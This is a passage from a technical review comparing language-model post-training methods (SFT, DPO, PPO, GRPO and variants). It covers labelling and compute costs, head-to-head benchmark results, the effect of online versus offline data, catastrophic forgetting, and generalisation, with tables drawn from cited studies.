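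| SFT or GCSL-bey, toxicity | Perspective API | 85,000 | 708 |
| DPO, toxicity | Perspective API | 425,000 | 3,542 |
| GRPO, mathematics | Program | 819,200 | 6,827 |

The last row is the GRPO baseline from Wang and colleagues, which by default generated eight answers to each of 256 problems in each of 400 steps. Human raters would be far too slow, because training would have to wait for 2,048 scores after every step. An online method therefore needs an automatic scorer, even if that scorer is based on human judgements.

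For small models, these rating hours can cost much more than the computing. Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour and a rater $20. PPO's extra 4.8 hours on the toxicity task would cost about $14, while having people score the 85,000 responses for SFT or GCSL would cost about $14,000. So if there are no scores yet, the choice of scorer can affect the budget more than the choice between online and offline training.

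A verifier takes a lot of work to set up but very little to produce each score. Wang and colleagues' main training set contained about 24,000 problems, each with a known answer, so a run with 819,200 responses would use each answer about 34 times. Somebody had to write those problems and find the answers. For code, somebody has to write the tests, and scoring how fast the code runs also requires reference solutions for comparison.

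A reward model trained on a fixed number of judgements can score an unlimited number of responses. At a minute each, a person would need 1,100 hours to label the 66,000 pairs used to train DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model. PPO could then use that model to score millions of responses without further labelling, while DPO could train directly on the same pairs, so the two methods can need the same number of human comparisons.

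Demonstrations usually take longer than comparisons because someone has to write them. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 demonstrations would take 2,500 hours, enough time for 150,000 one-minute comparisons. But a demonstration contains more information than a comparison because it gives the model a complete response to imitate.

Ratings from customers cost the developer almost nothing, because customers give them anyway, but they cover only the products that customers bought.

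### Can AI models supply the labels?

In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) used AI models to label a dataset of 22,558 pairs of accounts, which would have taken people a very long time to label. Each pair covers the same event or topic, and the task is to extract the statements that agree, conflict, or appear in only one account. Two language models proposed the matching and conflicting statements, and a panel of three models voted on each proposal. One of the models then identified the statements that appeared in only one account.

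Three human annotators reviewed 5,388 automatic labels from 120 pairs of accounts, about 0.5% of the dataset. They agreed with 83–96% of the labels, depending on the type. Agreement was lowest for conflicts. Reviewing existing labels doesn't reveal what the models missed, so another annotator labelled 100 pairs of accounts from scratch. Measured against this annotator's labels, the automatic labels had precision and recall above 90%.

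Hossain and Karmaker then used the same labels in three ways. The labels served as demonstrations for SFT and as the preferred responses for DPO, where a 1-billion-parameter model wrote most of the rejected responses. For reinforcement learning, a program calculated a reward by comparing each new response with the correct labels.

One set of reliable answers can therefore meet several of the table's requirements. A developer who already has demonstrations may need to do little more than run a small model to make pairs. These pairs are only useful if the small model's responses are worse, which is safer to assume for a difficult extraction task than for casual conversation. Hossain and Karmaker also found that a fraction of the training data gave much of the improvement, so labelling a small sample first could save money.

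### Tuning and debugging

The time for a single training run understates the total time a method takes if it needs many attempts to get right. Li and colleagues chose learning rates from five values. Trying all five on the code task would take 123 hours with PPO and 62 hours with GCSL-bey-NL. Li and colleagues don't report how many runs each method needed.

PPO also has more settings to choose. Lambert lists seven: the clipping range, $\lambda$, the weight of the value model's loss, the KL coefficient, the number of passes through each batch, the learning rate and the batch size. Testing two alternatives for each setting, one at a time, would take 15 runs including the original, or about 15 days on one GPU at 24.5 hours per run. Established defaults make this search unnecessary for many tasks, but they may not suit a new one.

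Offline methods need tuning too. Testing six cutoffs for SFT on the code task would take about 70 hours. For GCSL-bey, the developer must choose the number of bins and which low goals to remove, although Li and colleagues' defaults worked on all three tasks. DPO's $\beta$ also needs tuning, and each setting requires a separate evaluation because the training loss is a poor measure of response quality.

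Debugging is harder to measure. Lambert warns that the hardest errors in reinforcement learning don't stop the program. Training may include the prompt's tokens in the loss, attach the reward to the wrong token, or use outdated probabilities, and still seem to run normally. GRPO avoids the errors specific to a value model, but it can fail when every response in a group gets the same score and the code divides by a standard deviation of zero. SFT can also include the wrong tokens in its loss, but most of the other errors can't occur because it has no rewards or advantages.

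## Which methods produce better models in direct comparisons?

In direct comparisons, methods that train on fresh responses from the policy (online methods) usually produce better models than methods that train on a fixed dataset (offline methods), though they require more. They also tend to preserve more of the policy's existing abilities. The choice of loss function generally matters less than the choice between online and offline training. The ranking of offline methods varies. In one study, SFT beat DPO in small models but lost to it in a larger one.

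### Eight methods at four model sizes

Researchers who propose a method usually test it on their own models and data, so results from different papers are hard to compare. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares eight methods in a single software framework, with the same optimiser and learning rate for all. The eight do not include Quark or GCSL.

Li fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the 7,473 school mathematics problems in GSM8K's training set. SFT trained the models to imitate the dataset's solutions, while the preference methods trained them on pairs of their own answers. The table shows the percentage of 1,319 test problems that the models solved before this fine-tuning and after six of the methods. IPO is a version of DPO with a squared loss, and SGRPO is a version of GRPO. A dash means that Li didn't run that combination.

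| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, SFT was the best offline method and SimPO the worst. At 7 billion, SimPO came first and SFT came last, barely ahead of the untrained model. SGRPO, the online method, did best overall at 1.5 billion parameters. Li had too few GPUs to run it on the two larger models, so the study doesn't show whether online training would also have done best there.

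The differences almost disappeared on other tests. After training on GSM8K, five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems. That half-point gap is smaller than the test's sampling error. On three general reasoning tests, the averages for six methods were within 0.5 points of each other. The rankings therefore apply to the task the models trained on and are weak evidence of which method produces a better model overall.

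### Why did the ranking reverse?

Much of the reversal comes from formatting, although Li attributes it to model size. The scores above use strict matching, which counts an answer only if it appears in the expected format. More lenient matching looks for the number anywhere in the response. For the 7-billion-parameter models, strict and lenient matching give different rankings.

| Method | Strict matching | Lenient matching |
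|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With lenient matching, SimPO drops from first to fourth and is less than a point ahead of SFT. Its lenient score is lower than its strict one, probably because the lenient program sometimes extracts a different number from the response. SFT is still last, but DPO's lead over it shrinks from 7.4 points to 4.7.

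Formatting also explains why the 3-billion-parameter model appears worse than the one half its size. Before training, the larger model scored 10.7% with strict matching and 62.9% with lenient matching. In Li's original runs, SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the lenient score to 44.3%. DPO and SimPO lowered the lenient score even further. SFT therefore came out ahead at this size even though it made the model worse at finding the right number.

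The methods also learned from different data, with SFT using the dataset's solutions and the preference methods using pairs of the models' own answers. A model that solves 20% of the problems has a lot to learn from correct solutions, but one that already solves 76% may write better solutions than those in the dataset. SFT would then train it to copy weaker ones, a problem the preference methods avoided. Li didn't run SFT on the models' own correct answers, which would have tested this explanation.

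LoRA is another possible cause, since Li used it for the 7-billion-parameter models and full fine-tuning for the smaller ones. To check, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways. SFT scored 18.4% with full fine-tuning and 18.0% with LoRA, DPO scored 14.4% and 16.0%, and SimPO scored 6.9% with both. This suggests that LoRA isn't responsible. The evidence is limited, though, because the formatting problem dominates these scores and Li never fully fine-tuned the larger model.

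Using the same learning rate for every method can favor some methods over others. Li used $10^{-6}$ throughout, while other recent comparisons used $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$ for SFT. LoRA also usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so SFT may have been undertrained at 7 billion parameters.

Researchers normally repeat a run with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance. Because of a software error, Li's program never passed the seed to the part that shuffles the data, so most repeated offline runs were identical. Li fixed the error and repeated the offline runs at 1.5 billion parameters. SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to 38.7% and DPO's from 51.2% to 49.1%, but the order of the methods stayed the same. Li also repeated some runs at 3 billion parameters but none at 7 billion, so SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7 billion could easily be chance. DPO's lead over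 SFT is more likely to be real, although the data or the learning rate could explain it as well as model size.

### Do variants of DPO improve on it?

Li also compared 20 versions of DPO's loss on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each. None beat the original's 49.8% by a statistically significant margin, and SimPO was significantly worse at 38.2%. Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about 1 percentage point.

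The experiment was too small to support such a precise figure. ORPO, which combines a preference term with the SFT loss, averaged 53.9%, about 4 points more than DPO, but this lead wasn't significant under the strict threshold required for testing 19 alternatives at once. The experiment therefore can't rule out smaller leads. Li also used each variant's published settings without tuning them. In Matrenok and colleagues' chat experiments, by contrast, SimPO did at least as well as DPO.

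A poor loss can still produce a much worse model. Li trained the same model with three versions of GRPO, which scored 58.0%, 39.6% and 5.2%. The run with the lowest score broke down numerically. The results give little reason to expect a new variant of DPO to help, but they don't show that all losses are interchangeable.

### Is it the loss or the data?

In 2024, the main debate was whether DPO could replace PPO. DPO led many academic benchmarks, while the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) found that PPO beat DPO in every test, from dialogue to competition programming. PPO needed careful setup, including large batches, normalised advantages and a reference model slowly updated towards the policy, so its poor results elsewhere may be partly due to weaker implementations.

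Xu and colleagues also proved that any policy PPO can find from a set of preference pairs minimises DPO's loss, but that DPO can also find policies PPO can't, because it can favour responses nobody has judged. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one unjudged response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept unjudged responses rare.

PPO and DPO differ in both loss and data, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In a second study from 2024, Ivison and colleagues tried to separate the effects of data, loss and training procedure, but Li points out that both studies covered only two or three methods.

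In a later experiment, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*) kept DPO's loss and changed only how often they updated the copy of the policy that generated the responses. In offline training, they never updated the copy. In fully online training, they updated it after every step. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A verifier scored the mathematics answers and a reward model scored the chat responses, and those scores were used to form DPO's pairs.

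The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and results on two chat benchmarks, both judged by a language model.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, copy updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, copy updated every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
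| DPO, copy updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points in mathematics and by a much larger margin in chat. Online DPO and GRPO performed equally well in mathematics, and each won one of the chat benchmarks. PPO's advantage in 2024 probably came in large part from its use of fresh responses.

The responses can come from a slightly outdated copy of the policy. In mathematics, updating this copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. Less frequent updates make training more efficient, because the copy can generate many responses in parallel while the policy trains. On the chat task, however, updating the copy every 100 steps made training unstable.

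The version of DPO that matches GRPO trains online and needs a scorer, so it does not get two of DPO's "Yes" entries in the six-column table. Its remaining practical advantage over GRPO is that each update uses only two responses per prompt.

Online training also did better than offline training in a test of GRPO's loss. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) applied the loss both ways to a model that already solved 94.0% of GSM8K. The online version scored 93.7%, while the offline version fell to 87.3%, about the same as SFT's 87.6%. DPO scored 94.2%, but it used a learning rate ten times smaller and about a fortieth of the data, so it may have changed the model less. None of the methods meaningfully improved on the starting model, so the results show more about which methods avoid damaging a model than about which ones help it learn.

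### Does online data matter as much for larger models?

The benefit of online training may shrink as models grow. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to pick the one correct program out of two to five without running any of them. They compared GRPO with two methods that each leave out one part of it. Offline DPO doesn't use fresh responses, and RAFT imitates only correct answers. The table shows average accuracy over four test sets, in percent. Guessing would score 32.1%.

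| Training | 1.5B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.4 | 80.5 |
| GRPO, several updates per batch | 39.0 | 75.3 |
| DPO, offline | 21.1 | 73.9 |

The gap between GRPO and offline DPO fell from 23 points to less than 7. At 14 billion parameters, DPO used about a fifth as much compute per training step as GRPO, including data preparation.

After DPO, the small model gave a readable verdict in only 43% of cases, which partly explains its poor result. If 21.1% of all cases were correct, roughly half of the readable verdicts were right. The large gap at this size therefore reflects the damage DPO did to the small model more than how well it taught the task.

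Venkatkrishna and colleagues disagree with Lanchantin and colleagues about training on slightly old responses. Making several updates from each batch lowered GRPO's score by about 5 points at both sizes in the table, and by almost 10 points at 7 billion parameters. They suggest the results differ because their models write long chains of reasoning, while Lanchantin and colleagues' model didn't. The losses also differed, since Venkatkrishna and colleagues' partly online runs used GRPO and Lanchantin and colleagues' used DPO.

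Training on wrong answers mattered more in *Aletheia* than in Xiong and colleagues' mathematics experiments, where an improved version of RAFT came within 2 points of GRPO. In *Aletheia*, RAFT was about 12.6 points behind GRPO at every model size, and with the larger models its reward stopped rising or fell during training. Training on wrong answers may help more with judging programs than with solving problems, but the two studies also used different versions of RAFT.

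### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it could already do, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on one task and measured how much their accuracy changed on others, including mathematics and safety tests. For SFT, the models learned from correct responses by a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop means that accuracy rose slightly.

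| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
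| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT improved instruction following more, but GRPO caused much less forgetting in every case. To find the cause, Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty, which made little difference except when Llama was trained to follow instructions. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler method without advantages, reduced the gains in most cases but still caused little forgetting.

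Generating new answers during training made the biggest difference. SFT on the original model's own correct answers still caused a lot of forgetting, but when the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached similar accuracy on the trained task with little or no forgetting. This is rejection sampling in rounds, which needs a scorer but no value model or reference model.

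*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reached the same conclusion by training a 3-billion-parameter model with four losses. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE that uses only correct answers were online, while SimPO and SFT were offline. After training on science questions, the model had forgotten little with the online methods and much more with the offline ones. SimPO also learned from wrong answers, so learning from them doesn't explain why the online methods caused less forgetting.

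Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far the policy moves from the original. Suppose a policy answers a question with A 50% of the time and B 10% of the time, and both are correct. Reinforcing its correct answers in proportion to how often it writes them leads to 83% A and 17% B, with a KL divergence from the original policy of $\log(1/0.6)$, or 0.51. If the demonstrations all use B, SFT leads to a policy that always writes B, with a divergence of $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30. Both new policies are always correct, but the SFT policy moved much further. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with pass/fail rewards, a policy gradient method ends at the policy closest to the original among those that are always correct.

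Researchers took a small image classifier that could recognise digits and clothing, trained it to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. The classifier forgot less with SFT than with reinforcement learning when the SFT labels were the ones that kept it closest to its original behaviour. In language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

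Chen and colleagues report that this relationship doesn't always hold in their experiments. SFT on the original model's correct answers caused a lot of forgetting, although it should have caused little because those answers are a sample from the perfect policy closest to the original model. One possible reason for the forgetting is that SFT trains on only a few answers to each question and can overfit to them, which moves the policy further than training on the full distribution would.

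The learning rate may also explain part of the difference. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT forgets much less than people think. It points out that some studies use fixed settings or choose the learning rate only by performance on the new task. It also cites evidence that a lower rate can reduce forgetting with little loss of performance on that task. But when Chen and colleagues tried a lower rate, SFT forgot less but fell short on the new task, even after ten passes through the data.

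Li's results support using low learning rates. At a rate of $10^{-6}$, SFT raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score by 23 points and lowered its average on three general tests by only 0.2. But the general tests were multiple-choice, and may be less sensitive to forgetting than tests that require a written answer.

Online training doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities either. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama with online DPO on chat prompts alone, its MATH500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they trained it on both chat and mathematics prompts, its accuracy instead rose to 57.3%. Including a task in the training data may do more to preserve a model's performance on it than the choice of method.

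### Does SFT only memorise?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025), a widely cited paper, reported that models trained with SFT often fail when the task changes slightly, while models trained with reinforcement learning do better. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang et al., 2025) repeated the experiment and traced much of the failure to the training prompts.

One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. During training, the moves were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". In one test, the prompt replaced these words with the numbers 1 to 4. A Qwen model trained with SFT solved 98% of ordinary puzzles and none of the renumbered ones. When the researchers kept the numbers in the prompt but accepted the old words as answers, the success rate was 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the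 list of moves in the prompt, because it never changed during training.

In each SFT example, they replaced the names of the moves with random words, so the model had to read the instructions, and added written reasoning before the answer. The table shows the percentage of puzzles the Qwen model solved. Only the first column matches the training conditions.

| Training | Ordinary puzzle | Moves as numbers | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid, two boxes |
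|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 80 | 53 | 57 | 28 |
| SFT, both changes | 100 | 98 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
| GRPO | 90 | 69 | 34 | 36 | 10 |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed moves but didn't help with harder puzzles. Reasoning helped with two-box puzzles, and combining the two changes gave the best results. Results were similar in a card game that requires arithmetic, except when Llama had to use five cards instead of four. In that case, GRPO solved 37% of the problems and the best version of SFT solved 23%.

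The reasoning used for SFT came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, so these results don't show that SFT can replace reinforcement learning. The researchers still had to meet the requirements of an online method, but only once, and SFT could then pass the results on to other models. The comparison with GRPO is also weak for Llama on Sokoban, because Llama trained with GRPO solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles and had barely learned the task. Lin and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its average score on the same tests that they report, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

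Later work also emphasises the data more than the method. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT generalises as well as reinforcement learning given enough data from a suitable source. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) starts from pretrained models and finds that generalisation depends jointly on the data, the optimisation and how capable the model already is. SFT's loss therefore does not make its failures in these tests unavoidable.

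### How do developers combine the methods?

Developers can use different methods at different stages, so they rarely have to choose only one. For example, *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes a pipeline that uses most of the methods in turn.

| Stage | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Distillation | A stronger teacher model |
| Offline DPO, one pass through the data | Preference pairs and a reference model |
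| Reinforcement learning | A scorer for new responses |
| Two rounds of SFT | Selected demonstrations |
| Reinforcement learning with a value model | A scorer and a value model |

This pipeline's version of DPO divides the implicit reward by the response's length. Between stages, the developers often average the weights of several saved copies of the model. They found that averaging the copies from before and after SFT balanced the new abilities with what the model had learned from reinforcement learning. This fits the evidence on forgetting, since SFT on outside data could otherwise undo some of the earlier gains.

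Developers of larger models have combined methods in similar ways. Tülu 3's developers used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a verifier. DeepSeek alternated SFT and reinforcement learning to make DeepSeek-R1, and GLM-5.2's developers used SAO for part of the model's reinforcement learning.

The order matters because online training can reinforce only what the policy already does occasionally. Without prior SFT, Lin and colleagues' models earned little or no reward in Sokoban and the card game. Ten steps of SFT on worked examples were enough for the models to start learning with GRPO.
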